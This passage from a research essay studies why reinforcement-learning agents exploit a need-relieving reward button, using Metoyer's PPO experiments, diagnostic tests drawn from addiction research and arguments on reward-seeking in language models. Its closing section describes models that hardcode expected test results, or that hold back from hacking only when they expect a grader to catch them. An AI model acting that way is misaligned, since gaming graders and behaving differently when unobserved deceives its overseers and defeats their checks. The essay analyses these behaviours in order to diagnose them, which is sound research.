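Metoyer used a smaller problem, where what the agents should have done can be calculated. DoorKey, the key-and-door puzzle, allows 640 steps per episode. The agent receives no task reward until it reaches the goal, when it gets up to 1, depending on its speed. According to the Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, the puzzle's documentation, this sparse reward makes the puzzle difficult for standard methods.

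Metoyer rewarded agents for relieving three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Keramati and Gutkin's *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014) had similarly defined an animal's reward as any reduction in the distance between its bodily state and an ideal state.

Each need starts at 0.5 and grows by a fixed amount per step, up to a maximum of 1. The drive is the sum of the squared needs, and it starts at 0.75. At each step, the agent's reward is the amount by which the drive falls, so the reward is negative if the drive rises. A press brings the drive to zero.

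The agents learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly in small steps. PPO scores an action by its advantage, which is how much better the outcome was than the agent's value estimate. Many programs also normalise the advantages by rescaling each small batch to a standard average and spread. Metoyer trained agents with and without normalisation and counted a run as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90 per cent of episodes near the end of training.

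| Puzzle | Need growth per step | Advantages normalised | Solved without the button | Solved with the button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Yes | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | No | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Yes | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | No | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | Yes | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

KeyCorridor is a similar puzzle that ends when the agent picks up a ball behind a locked door. The four DoorKey rows add up to the earlier totals of 71 and 2 out of 80. Agents trained on the task reward alone, with normalised advantages, solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs. Rewarding the relief of slowly growing needs therefore helped a great deal, but adding the button made the agents perform worse than agents with no needs.

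### The most that pressing can earn

An agent that presses the button at the start of an episode earns 0.75. If its needs grow by 1/40 per step, they return to 0.5 after 20 steps. The agent loses 0.75 over those steps, and the next press only recovers that loss.

Metoyer turned this into a proof. Writing D₀ for the drive at the start and D_T for the drive at the end, the rewards for relief are

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_T₋₁ − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

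Every drive in between cancels out. Keramati and Gutkin had made the same point about animals: without discounting, the reward for a change in bodily state depends only on where the animal starts and finishes. The drive is never negative, so the total cannot exceed D₀, which is 0.75. With a discount factor of g, the total is

D₀ − (1 − g)(D₁ + gD₂ + … + gᵀ⁻²D_T₋₁) − gᵀ⁻¹D_T

This cannot exceed D₀ either. The limit holds for every policy, however often the agent presses, because a press only sets the next drive to zero.

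An agent that never reaches the goal can therefore earn at most 0.75 in an episode. Solving the puzzle could still earn less, because growing needs reduce the agent's reward while it walks. To check, Metoyer found the shortest solution to each of 200 random DoorKey layouts, between 9 and 26 steps long, and added up the rewards. At g = 0.99, these solutions earned at least 1.42 with slow-growing needs and 1.19 with fast-growing ones. Adding one or two presses raised these minimums to 1.48 and 1.46.

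At the slower rate, the best of these solutions pressed once on 143 layouts and twice on 57. At the faster rate, it pressed twice on all of them. In an exact calculation on a smaller grid, the optimal policy also presses once or twice and reaches the goal, but gains only 0.012 or 0.048 by pressing.

The button problem behaves the same way if the button pays 1 the first time and nothing afterwards. At R = 2 and g = 0.9, the best policy is to press once and then always work, which is worth 9.53, compared with 9.47 for always working. Exploiting a reward can therefore be optimal and almost harmless, so checking only whether an agent ever pressed the button would show little about whether it did its job.

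Metoyer calculated the returns on the 200 layouts after the experiments had finished. This timing matters less than it would for a statistical test, because anyone can repeat the calculations. However, they cover only a sample of layouts and assume that the agent sees the whole grid, whereas the real agents saw only a seven-by-seven area. The difference in view is not a serious problem, because agents with the same limited view solved the puzzle when they had no working button, and their policies would have earned about as much with a working button by not pressing it.

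### What the agents learned instead

Metoyer measured how random the agents' behaviour was by its entropy, which is 1.95 when seven actions are equally likely. In the four DoorKey settings, the typical agent's entropy at the end of training was between 1.84 and 1.94 with a button and between 0.07 and 1.14 without one. The agents with a button picked up the key in 73 to 92 per cent of episodes but opened the door in only 14 to 17 per cent.

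Metoyer's agents also did not press especially often. They pressed on 6 to 10 per cent of steps when needs grew slowly and 19 to 27 per cent when needs grew fast, compared with 14 per cent for a completely random agent. They had apparently learned something about when to press, but Metoyer thinks it safer to say that they failed to learn the task than that they learned to tamper.

When Metoyer replayed the trained agents on the 200 layouts, their average returns were typically between 0.69 and 0.72. This was close to the maximum for an agent that never solves the puzzle, but less than half the return from the best solutions.

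An exploration trap does not explain this well, because the agent reached the goal at least once in 79 of the 80 runs. In half of all runs, it did so within the first 27,000 or so of 2 million steps. In a typical run with slow-growing needs, the agent still reached the goal in about 2 per cent of episodes at the end of training. If that rate held throughout, it reached the goal about 60 times.

Metoyer considers Çağatan and Zhao's language models the closest parallel. Unlike those models, most of Metoyer's agents never settled on a strategy. They kept reaching the goal by chance without learning to return to it. Of the 77 runs that reached the goal and later failed, only 7 had shown clear signs of learning the task before their success declined.

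### Charging for the button

Metoyer then subtracted a fixed cost for each press, using slow-growing needs and normalised advantages.

| Cost per press | Runs solved | Average success during training | Share of steps spent pressing | Typical episode length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 4% | 6.1% | 635 steps |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 15% | 4.3% | 627 steps |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 60% | 1.0% | 35 steps |
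| 1 | 20 of 20 | 82% | 0.0% | 22 steps |

The penalty for pressing the button must have worked by changing what the agents learned, because solving the puzzle was already optimal without it. When there was no penalty, the typical agent pressed about 39 times per episode. With a penalty of 0.01 per press, that many presses would subtract 0.39 from its reward, about half of the most that relief can add. With a penalty of 0.1, they would subtract 3.9, more than five times that maximum, so an agent behaving almost at random would lose a lot of reward.

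This result surprised Metoyer, who had predicted that only 3 of 20 runs would solve the puzzle at a cost of 0.1. Based on the small-grid calculation, the optimal policy should stop pressing once the cost exceeds 0.0114, but Metoyer expected the trained agents to continue. Seven of the 20 agents still pressed at least once per episode, but they solved the puzzle anyway. Metoyer tested no costs between 0.01 and 0.1, so the experiment does not show exactly where the behaviour changes.

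Unlike a price rise in Becker and Murphy's theory, this charge got the agent to resume the task even though doing the task had been the best plan all along. An agent's response to a price therefore does not prove that its earlier behaviour was optimal.

### Picking up the same key again

Agents without a button sometimes relieved a need by dropping the key and picking it up again, since every pick-up counted. With normalised advantages, the number of agents that did this in DoorKey rose with the growth rate, from 0 of 20 at 1/160 to 4 at 1/60, 9 at 1/40 and 18 at 1/30.

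It was a bad strategy. Metoyer later tested nine agents that had learned it at an even faster growth rate of 1/20. Their average return was −0.94, because their other two needs stayed close to the maximum while they handled the key.

Metoyer had predicted that this was an exploration trap, in which agents adopt the habit before they first find the goal. To test this, Metoyer started agents in the same room as the goal early in training and expected at most 4 of 20 to develop the habit. Ten of 20 did, compared with 9 of 20 without these starts.

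This is good evidence that the agents needed more than an early encounter with the goal, but it does not rule out every kind of exploration trap. An agent that starts beside the goal can learn to walk to it without learning to use the key on the door. Starting in state B of the button problem has the same limitation.

Normalising advantages had a clearer effect. At a growth rate of 1/40, 27 of 60 agents repeatedly picked up the key with normalisation, and none of 60 did without it. Metoyer had not predicted this but confirmed it in a new set of runs, where 9 of 20 agents did so with normalisation and none of 20 without. So the habit depended on how the training method scaled its learning signals, even though this scaling does not change which policy is optimal.

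In KeyCorridor, the habit was temporary. At the fastest growth rate, the typical agent peaked at 28 pick-ups per episode, but by the end of training almost all agents had stopped, and every run solved the puzzle. Someone who had ended training early might have concluded that the agents were trapped in the habit.

### Failures that are hard to classify

The agents with a button do not clearly fit distorted value learning either, since that would require them to overestimate the value of pressing it. Metoyer did not report such an overestimate. An early claim that the agents' value estimates favoured picking up the key again was also wrong, because agents that solve the puzzle show the same pattern.

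Metoyer proposes a different explanation. An almost random agent presses the button often enough to keep its needs low, so it already collects nearly all the reward that relief can provide. The agent also gets relief often but rarely reaches the goal. When PPO normalises a batch, the many small signals from the button may set the scale and weaken the effect of one success. The agent could then reach the goal repeatedly and still learn too little from each visit, even without any false belief about the button.

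This explanation is plausible but untested. Agents with a button also failed when Metoyer turned normalisation off. However, all 20 agents trained on the task reward alone failed too, so that comparison cannot show whether the scaling was the cause.

*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) describes another failure that is hard to classify. An agent's current behaviour determines what data it learns from next. If it also uses one network for every part of a task, improving at one part can slow learning on the others. The agent then learns one part at a time, with long plateaus, even when learning several at once would be better. During a plateau, the agent may seem to have settled on a poor policy when it is still learning, but slowly.

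Metoyer's results come from two small puzzles. The program also failed to register opened doors during the first episode in each of 16 parallel copies of the puzzle. Those episodes were at most about 0.5% of training, and the error affected runs both with and without the button, so it is unlikely to explain the large difference between the two sets of runs. Metoyer recorded predictions before each main round of experiments and reported that 9 of 23 hypotheses failed, but the only evidence of when the predictions were made is Metoyer's own records.

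A bigger limitation is that nearly all the runs used the same PPO settings, including a small bonus for random behaviour. This bonus can keep a policy random when other learning signals are weak, and Metoyer considers it the most important setting left untested. If agents with a free button solved the puzzle once the bonus was smaller, that setting would explain more of their failure than the button alone.

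## Tests that tell the three causes apart

Metoyer worked out what the agents in the key-and-door puzzle should have done but could not establish why they failed to do it. Part of the difficulty is that many combinations of goals and reasoning lead to the same actions, so watching what any agent does cannot reveal why it does it.

### One behaviour, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove this in general. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, the process that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's reasoning, good and bad. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's policy π if p(R) = π.

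Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the person's policy π, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so more observation cannot help. Every possible reward function is still compatible with π, because there is always a planner that outputs π whatever reward function it is given.

For an agent that always presses the button in the button problem, with g = 0.9, all of these descriptions fit:

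| What the agent wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| 1 per press, 2 for finished work | Finds the best plan |
| 1 per press, 3 for finished work | Overestimates the button |
| 1 per press, 3 for finished work | Has never learned what work pays |
| −1 per press, −2 for finished work | Finds the worst plan |
| Nothing | Presses whatever it wants |
| 1 for each action that its policy prescribes | Takes the highest immediate reward |

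The first three rows are optimal exploitation, distorted value learning and an exploration trap. No number of presses would be evidence against the last three, even though they seem absurd.

Scientists usually break such ties by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The absurd descriptions are simple by this measure, because a program for the policy needs only a few more instructions to become "wants nothing and follows this policy". Armstrong and Mindermann prove that these descriptions are close to the simplest ones compatible with the policy in any programming language that can express such steps briefly. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner also takes only a few instructions, so simplicity cannot distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

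They also conjecture that the description most people would accept is much more complicated than the absurd ones. Their reasons are that human biases take a lot of information to specify, that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple way to separate what people want from how they reason. The conjecture is less convincing, because human behaviour is itself complicated and the acceptable description might be the shortest way to generate it. But the result about reversed signs does not depend on it.

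In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong describes an agent that presses one button until an outsider presses a third, then switches to the second, and switches back if the outsider presses the third again. The agent might value the first button, in which case the outsider is overriding its wishes. It might value the second, in which case the outsider is setting it free. Or the outsider might be changing which button it enjoys, in which case it is always rational. Armstrong specifies the agent's whole program, but the program does not determine which of these explanations is right.

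Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers have to assume something about a person's reasoning or wants that they cannot learn by observation. Economists who study addiction make different assumptions. Becker and Murphy assume that the addict plans well and infer what the addict wants, while Bernheim and Rangel assume that some choices are mistakes.

### What designers know about an artificial agent

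Designers of an artificial agent start with much more information. They wrote the given reward, so they don't have to infer it. This rules out half of the table above if the question is how well the agent pursues that reward. They can also change the reward to see what happens, read the agent's value estimates, and run several copies of the agent under different conditions.

Schulz and Scheuber (2026) point out in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* that comparing an agent with a copy that skipped some experience shows exactly what that experience changed. Researchers usually can't make this comparison with people. To compare how the copies learn, researchers must also copy the training program's stored experience and running statistics, since these affect later updates.

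However, the given reward is only what the designers used to train the agent. The trained network may pursue something else that happened to accompany reward during training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent remains capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this problem in a toy setting. It trains agents to seek one object, or one object and then another, and examines what they will seek in unfamiliar situations.

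Suppose an agent learned to press the button at R = 2. It might want reward, or it might want to press buttons. Both goals are consistent with everything it did in training and with its policy being optimal under the given reward. We can therefore say the agent made no mistake about the given reward even if we don't know whether it wants reward.

Knowing more about how an agent works helps only up to a point. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an agent acts on an internal model of the world, and derive limits on how well its past behaviour can predict what it will do in new situations. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that calling a system goal-directed only describes how well a formal model fits it. On that view, there may be no hidden goal, but a policy would still earn 10 when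 another would earn 14.21.

### What each cause predicts

A test is useful only if the competing explanations predict different results, and many experiments can fail this condition. Schulz and Scheuber give an example from animal research. In the 1960s, Seligman and Maier found that dogs given shocks they could not control later failed to escape shocks they could have ended. The dogs might have learned that nothing they did mattered. Or passivity might be an animal's normal response to long shocks, which it overcomes by learning that it has control. Both explanations predicted the same behaviour in every shock experiment for decades.

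Amat and colleagues distinguished between these explanations by silencing part of the prefrontal cortex in rats while the rats learned to stop shocks by turning a wheel. If passivity came from learning that one has no control, these rats should not have become passive, because they could stop the shocks. But the next day they were as passive as rats that had never had control, which supports the second explanation.

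The following table lists seven tests of an agent that keeps using an exploit, such as the button.

| Test | Optimal exploitation | Distorted value learning | Exploration trap | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare its return with the best achievable | Equal | Lower | Lower | The best policy may be unknown |
| Compare its estimates with measured returns | They match | Exploit overrated | Alternative underrated | The estimates may not drive its choices |
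| Make the exploit worthless without retraining | Stops if it plans ahead | Continues if it uses stored values | Sees nothing better to do | Depends on the learning method |
| Charge for the exploit | Stops at a price one can calculate | Price may rise with use | Stops once the exploit looks worse than the underrated alternative | The charge also changes what it learns |
| Teach it the task | Returns to the exploit and gains | Returns to the exploit and loses | Keeps doing the task | The lesson may be incomplete or too strong |
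| Train it longer | Continues | Improves or gets worse, depending on the fault | Continues until it explores enough | Training may stop too early |
| Offer to restrict its future choices | Declines | Declines | Declines | It may not understand the offer |

### Returns and estimates

Comparing a policy's return with the maximum possible return distinguishes optimal exploitation from the other two causes. In the button problem with g = 0.9, always pressing earns the maximum of 10 when R = 2, but falls 4.21 short of the maximum when R = 3.

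Jueng found the best policy for the small grid using value iteration, which updates the value of every state from the environment's known rules until the values stop changing.

In a large environment, nobody can calculate the best policy. But if a person, another program or a search finds a better policy than the agent's, that is enough to prove the agent is making a mistake. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the agent isn't making a mistake.

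The comparison must also use the agent's own discount factor. When Jueng set it to 0, the agents never reached the goal, and their undiscounted return was −6.1, compared with a best possible return of 9.3. This shortfall is not evidence of faulty learning, because an agent that gives no weight to later rewards has no reason to approach the goal until it is one step away.

The agents' value estimates can distinguish the two kinds of mistake. This table compares three agents that press the button except for occasional random choices. The distorted agent has Redish's dopamine surge of 0.025 and has pressed 1,000 times. "Work once" means one round of work followed by pressing forever.

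| Agent | Estimate for pressing | Actual return | Estimate for work | Actual return if it works once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal, R = 2 | 10 | 10 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Distorted, R = 3 | 16.29 | 10 | 15.89 | 10.8 |
| Trapped, R = 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10.8 |

Checking only the action the trapped agent takes would miss its error. To find the error, someone has to force a copy of the agent to work and measure the result. Checking the agent's records may reveal the same thing with less effort. Jueng's program logs the agent's estimates for every action before each choice, and whether the agent chose at random. When the pit gave a reward of 5, every training episode ended in a pit, which is strong evidence that the agents had too little experience of the goal.

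The prediction error can also reveal distorted learning. Once the optimal and trapped agents have settled on pressing, their prediction errors are close to zero. In the distorted agent, the surge keeps producing a positive error however often the agent presses. The blocking experiments with cocaine and nicotine tested for such an error indirectly, but designers can read an agent's error directly.

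An incorrect estimate does not necessarily explain a choice. After 50,000 episodes on the original grid, the largest error in the values Jueng's agents had learned averaged 0.34, yet they preferred an optimal action in 98.5 per cent of states. The exceptions were states far from the start that the agents rarely visited.

Designers can test whether an error affects an agent's behavior by correcting it in a copy of the agent. If they change the distorted agent's estimates to their true values, it starts working, at least for a while. Raising the trapped agent's estimate for work from 0 to 10.8 is enough to make it work too. Correcting the optimal agent's estimates doesn't change its behavior.

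This check is harder in a neural network, where changing one estimate can alter many others. It also does not work for agents that do not use a value estimate to choose actions, such as Metoyer's, or for distortions that arise only at the moment of choice, as in Zhang and colleagues' model.

### Making the reward worthless

Outcome devaluation is a standard test of whether an animal acts for the sake of a particular reward. Psychologists first train a rat to press a lever for food. They then make the food less attractive while the rat is away from the lever, for instance by letting it eat its fill or by pairing the food with an injection that makes it sick. Finally, they return the rat to the lever but provide no food.

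A rat that presses because it expects and wants food, which psychologists call goal-directed behaviour, should press less. A rat that presses out of habit should continue, because the lever itself triggers the action. The last stage must provide no food, or even a habitual rat could learn from eating it that pressing was no longer worthwhile. *Relative expected value of drugs versus competing rewards underpins vulnerability* explains that only expectations can guide the choice when the outcomes are absent.

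*Predictive representations* (2024) describes how researchers translated this distinction into reinforcement learning in 2005. A goal-directed agent is model-based, meaning that it chooses by predicting and evaluating the consequences of its actions. A habitual agent is model-free and relies on stored values that change only with further experience.

*Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect* (Hogarth, 2020) uses such evidence to examine whether people with addictions take drugs out of habit. In the human version of the test, participants might learn that one response earns points for a drug and another earns points for food. Researchers then reduce the value of one reward and see which response participants choose before they receive any more rewards. The paper reports that smokers chose tobacco less often after smoking their fill, reading health warnings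 or taking nicotine through the nose.

If addiction made people act out of habit, drug users should respond less to devaluation than other people, and heavily dependent users should respond less than lightly dependent ones. Hogarth found 11 tests of these predictions, some of which used rewards other than drugs. Eight contradicted the habit theory. In the other three, drug users or the more dependent users did respond less to devaluation, but they also knew less about which stimuli, responses and rewards went together. Hogarth argues that they were probably paying less attention to the task. Someone who does not know which response earns tobacco cannot avoid that response when tobacco loses its value.

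The animal evidence supports the habit explanation more strongly. In four studies, devaluation reduced rats' efforts to get food but not their efforts to get a drug. Hogarth replies that habits seldom appear when rats can choose between two levers, and that they disappear as soon as the rats receive the devalued drug again. People usually have alternatives and usually receive the drug they seek, so there is good reason to doubt that such habits explain much human addiction.

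Researchers still disagree about the role of habit in addiction. In *Does compulsion explain addiction?*, Heinz, Gutwinski and colleagues object that Hogarth's approach treats habit and goal-directed choice as the work of separate brain systems. They continue the argument in *Habitual Drug Intake Is Hard to Change* (2025). The brain areas involved in habit and goal-directed choice overlap considerably, so a failure to find pure habits may not mean that habit plays no part.

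Hogarth's conclusion also differs from Becker and Murphy's, because a person can take a drug in pursuit of a goal while overestimating how much it will help. In one experiment, smokers who had just smoked as much as they wanted chose tobacco more often after the researchers worsened their mood. Hogarth takes this as evidence that low mood raises the value people expect from a drug. The experiment does not show whether that expectation is accurate.

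The same limitation applies to artificial agents. Suppose an agent has learned to press the button at R = 2, and designers tell it that the button now gives no reward, then test it with learning switched off. A model-based agent switches to work. A Q-learning agent keeps pressing because its stored estimate is still 10. That estimate was correct, and pressing was optimal, when the agent learned. The agent would persist in the same way if its estimate had been distorted, so the test shows how it chooses but not whether it learned correctly.

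Even a model-based agent may fail the test. In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) trained agents in environments with two end points, one with a reward of 4 and the other with a reward of 2. They then cut the reward of 4 to 1 and confined the agents to a small zone around that end point while they experienced the change. An agent that used its model well would afterwards head for the end point with the reward of 2 from almost everywhere else.

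Two well-known model-based programs, PlaNet and DreamerV2, adapted poorly in a version with a simulated robot arm. Earlier work had found the same weakness in MuZero. In a simple grid, Wan and colleagues compared three model-based methods that had learned the original task about equally well, and only one adapted. One of the others updated only the value of its current state, so the drop in reward never affected its values for states outside the zone. The third predicted two steps ahead assuming it would keep following its old policy.

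Devaluation is therefore most useful after designers have shown that the same kind of agent can pass the test on an ordinary reward. Schulz and Scheuber suggest further checks, such as testing what the agent knows about each outcome and training identical copies for different lengths of time. If long training creates a habit, only the copy trained longer should ignore devaluation, whereas both should ignore it if the agent plans poorly. If the agent has separate parts for planning and habit, researchers could also disable the habit part and see whether the agent begins to respond to devaluation.

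Few studies of machines have met this standard. Schulz and Scheuber examined 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced comparable states in them. Three tested a psychiatric theory against its rivals, and none was conclusive.

### Charging for each press

A charge differs from devaluation because the agent experiences the new payoff and can learn from it. Let c be the charge per press, so that a press pays 1 − c. Two presses are worth as much as one round of work when

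(1 − c)(1 + g) = gR

At g = 0.9 and R = 2, this gives c = 0.053. The optimal agent presses when the charge is below c and works when it is above c. If the charge and the step size are both 0.1, a learning agent's estimate for pressing falls below its estimate for work after 11 presses, and it begins to switch to work.

Suppose an agent at R = 3 has never worked and estimates the value of work at 0. Under a charge of c, its estimate for pressing moves from 10 towards 10(1 − c). This estimate stays above 0 unless c is greater than 1, so the agent keeps pressing without trying work even when the charge takes nearly all its reward. At a charge of 1.1, it first tries work after 239 presses, and at a charge of 2, after 69.

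| Charge per press | Optimal agent, R = 2 | Trapped agent, R = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | Presses | Presses |
| 0.1 | Works | Presses |
| 0.9 | Works | Presses |
| 1.1 | Works | Works |

The trapped agent continues even when the charge takes 90 per cent of its reward because it falsely estimates the value of work at 0, not because it is compulsive. It responds correctly to the charge, and would have stopped once the charge passed 0.5 if it had estimated work at 5.

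The distorted agent's response depends on how it learns about the charge. If the designers deduct the charge from its reward, Redish's equation discards the resulting negative errors so, taken literally, no charge will ever stop the agent. If the agent knows the charge and subtracts it from its estimate for pressing before choosing, it stops when the charge exceeds the difference between its estimates for pressing and for work. With a correct estimate of 14.21 for work, the charge must be above 2.08 after 1,000 presses and above 24.58 after 10,000. If an agent needs a larger charge to stop it after longer use, that is good evidence for a fault like Redish's.

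Other distortions are harder to detect this way. If the surge were 0.5 and the equation had no floor, the agent would act as though a press were worth 1.5, and a charge of only 0.079 would stop it at R = 3, close to the 0.053 that stops the optimal agent at R = 2. To interpret the result, designers need to know that an agent with correct estimates would not press at R = 3 even without a charge.

A penalty can also change how an agent learns. In Metoyer's key-and-door puzzle, penalizing use of the button led agents to do a task that was already optimal without the penalty. Economists face a similar ambiguity when smokers respond to taxes, since several rival theories of addiction predict that response.

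Persisting despite harm is ambiguous for a different reason. Some researchers measure compulsion by whether rats keep taking a drug when they get an electric shock for it. Hogarth points out that a rat might accept the shocks because it values the drug highly. In 11 of the 15 animal studies that Hogarth reviewed, the animals that persisted also valued the drug more by some other measure, such as how hard they would work for it. Studies of people's hypothetical drug purchases are consistent with this. Dependence is more consistently related to how much of a drug people would take at a low price than to the price at which they would stop buying it.

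Designers can then remove the charge as a second test. The optimal agent goes back to pressing the button, as long as it tries the button often enough to notice that the charge is gone. The trapped agent keeps working, because the charge made it discover that work yields more reward.

### Teaching the agent to work

A more direct test of whether an agent lacks experience is to give it that experience. The designers can replay recordings of completed work until the agent has learned how much reward the work brings, then let it choose freely.

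At R = 2, the optimal agent immediately goes back to pressing, because it still values pressing at 10 and the recordings only confirm its estimate of 9.9 for work. Switching back gives it a higher return than the 9.47 it would have earned by continuing to work.

The trapped agent at R = 3 stays at work. Once the recordings have raised its estimate for work above 10, it prefers to work, and its own experience then confirms that work yields more reward.

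The distorted agent at R = 3 also chooses work at first if the lesson leaves it with correct estimates for both actions. But its occasional random presses slowly raise its estimate for the button again, and after about 3,400 choices it goes back to favoring the button. In the first 1,000 choices, these presses remove less than a third of work's estimated advantage, so if the test ended there, teaching would appear to have cured the agent.

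The lesson must also correct the agent's estimate for the button. If it contains only recordings of work, an agent that has pressed 1,000 times estimates pressing at 16.29 and work at 15.89 at most, so it goes back to the button immediately, as the optimal agent does. The designers can still tell the two apart by their returns, because going back lowers the distorted agent's return by 4.21 and raises the optimal agent's by 0.53.

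Too much training can also make the test misleading. If an agent adjusts its policy directly from its own choices, intensive training on recordings of work might make it almost certain to work. At R = 2, it would then seldom press the button and might not rediscover that pressing gives more reward. An observer might conclude that the agent had been trapped at the button, when in fact the training had left it stuck at work. Leaving the agent some random choices after training reduces this risk.

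### More training or a stronger learner

Extra training has different effects on each agent. Suppose all three choose at random one time in ten and have a step size of 0.1. The trapped agent begins with its estimate of 0 for work, and the distorted agent begins with correct estimates. This is what each prefers as training continues:

| Choices so far | Optimal, R = 2 | Distorted, R = 3 | Trapped, R = 3 |
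|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Press | Work | Press |
| 2,000 | Press | Work | Work |
| 5,000 | Press | Press | Work |

The trapped agent looks like the optimal one after 500 choices, and the distorted agent looks like the optimal one after 5,000. A designer who checked at all three times could tell the agents apart. If an agent starts to press late in training and its return falls, a fault in learning explains this better than a lack of experience does.

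An agent that presses because of random errors tends to improve with training. But a trapped agent that explores too little may never change, so its persistence would not be evidence that pressing was optimal.

Training a copy that explores more is often more informative. Q-learning can learn the best policy while the agent follows a different one, even a random one. Jueng confirmed this on the original grid, where agents that made all their training choices at random still learned a route to the goal that earned the maximum return. The pits carried their usual penalty in that test, so it does not show whether random behaviour would also have helped when the pits gave a reward of 5.

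Another test is to compare the agent with a stronger learner that has the same reward and discount factor. If the stronger learner finds a better policy, the first agent was making a mistake under the given reward. If it also uses the exploit, the exploit is more likely to be optimal, although both agents may have missed the same alternative. The discount factors must match because a more patient learner might avoid the exploit simply because it is solving a different problem.

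### Offering to remove the button

Some of the clearest evidence against Becker and Murphy's model came from people who bet that they would quit smoking or who set limits on their own phone use. Designers could give an agent a similar way to commit itself by letting it disable the button permanently.

Under any of the three causes, the agent should refuse to give up the button. At R = 2, the optimal agent would lose 0.53 by giving it up. At R = 3, the trapped agent expects to lose 10 because it believes work is worth nothing, but it would soon earn more without the button. The distorted agent would also refuse, because it believes pressing is worth more than work.

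An agent that accepts therefore has some other problem, such as time inconsistency. The present-biased agent that foresaw its own lapses would have given something up to remove the button, even though it estimated every reward correctly. The offer helps detect a conflict between what an agent prefers now and what it expects to prefer later, which we could easily mistake for distorted learning if we used only the other six tests.

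People may accept a restriction even when they don't expect their willpower to fail. *Conquering the inner couch potato* tests whether people rule out an easy option because its presence makes the harder one less attractive. For example, someone who disconnects the television before studying may be removing a distraction rather than guarding against a later change of mind.

A refusal is also hard to interpret in a learning agent. *Don't Let Me Do That!* reviews models of precommitment, which means acting now to prevent a later choice, and many of them use temporal-difference learning. An agent that learns this way needs a value for the restricted future before it can prefer that future, and it may have no such value if it has never experienced one like it.

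Small details of a model can also affect whether an agent precommits. *Discounting of reward sequences* compares two models that discount a single future reward in the same way. In published simulations, one appeared to precommit and the other did not. In unpublished simulations, the second also precommitted after researchers changed one quantity from the total reward available in a trial to the reward still remaining. Before treating a refusal to precommit as evidence of consistent preferences, designers should therefore check that the agent accepts a restriction when doing so clearly brings more reward.

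## What the evidence shows about language models

Designers can calculate the best policy for the button problem and read a Q-learning agent's estimates from a table, but nobody can do either for a language model that writes software. Researchers have to use the model's behaviour, its written reasoning and the effects of changing its training to infer why it cheats.

Someone who calls a model's hack rational may mean that no other policy would have earned more reward in training. Or they may mean that the model hacks because it is reward-seeking, which means that it chooses actions because of a belief about what earns reward. Either claim can be true without the other. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives examples of hacking with and without reward-seeking:

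| | Not reward-seeking | Reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks | The CoastRunners boat circles for points but has no concept of reward | A model concludes that writing the expected test results into its program will score higher, and does so |
| Does not hack | A model solves a coding task without thinking about its score | A model considers the same trick, expects a grader to catch it, and solves the task |

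The boat example shows that a policy can exploit a reward without representing it. The model in the bottom right cell behaves as its designers intended, but it might stop doing so if it predicted nobody was checking.

### Reward as a cause and as a goal

Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training a model with reward does not necessarily make reward its goal. In common training methods, reward is a number that the training program uses to adjust the network. The adjustment strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action, which need not refer to reward.

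*Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) repeats Turner's example of an AI that collects trash. The AI might learn a rule to grab whenever its trash detector responds to something near the centre of its view. Each reward strengthens the rule, although the AI never has to predict a reward.

An agent could learn to press the button at R = 2 in the same way, by acquiring the rule "in state A, press". Its policy would be optimal, but reward would only have shaped the rule. Ring and Orseau define their reinforcement learner as an agent that maximises reward, so it uses the delusion box. On Turner's account, a trained network that has never tampered need not have any tendency to start, because it has received no reward for tampering.

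This shows that reward-seeking is not automatic, but it could still be likely. The best reply is that, even on Turner's account, training may strengthen reward-seeking more than it strengthens narrower rules. Training can strengthen a trash-grabbing rule only when there is trash to grab, whereas the strategy "work out what the grader rewards, then do it" can succeed on almost any task. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes this point about goals that apply in every context. Language models are also trained on text about graders and rewards before reinforcement learning begins, so they have the concept that the boat lacked.

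### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

An original calculation illustrates the reply. Suppose designers divide 1,000 rounds of training equally among several tasks. Each task has its own habit, which earns full reward only on that task, while the general strategy of pleasing the grader earns full reward on every task. Each round increases the weight of the general strategy and of the current task's habit by 1 per cent. The general strategy starts with one-thousandth the weight of each habit.

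| Number of tasks | Growth of each habit | Growth of the general strategy | Final weight of the general strategy, relative to each habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21,000 times | 21,000 times | 0.001 |
| 2 | 145 times | 21,000 times | 0.14 |
| 4 | 12 times | 21,000 times | 1.7 |
| 10 | 2.7 times | 21,000 times | 7.7 |

The total amount of training is the same in every row. More tasks leave less training for each habit, but the general strategy benefits from all the training. But the general strategy can gain at most a factor of 21,000 on the habits, so if it started out a million times rarer, it would still be rarer at the end, no matter how varied the training was.

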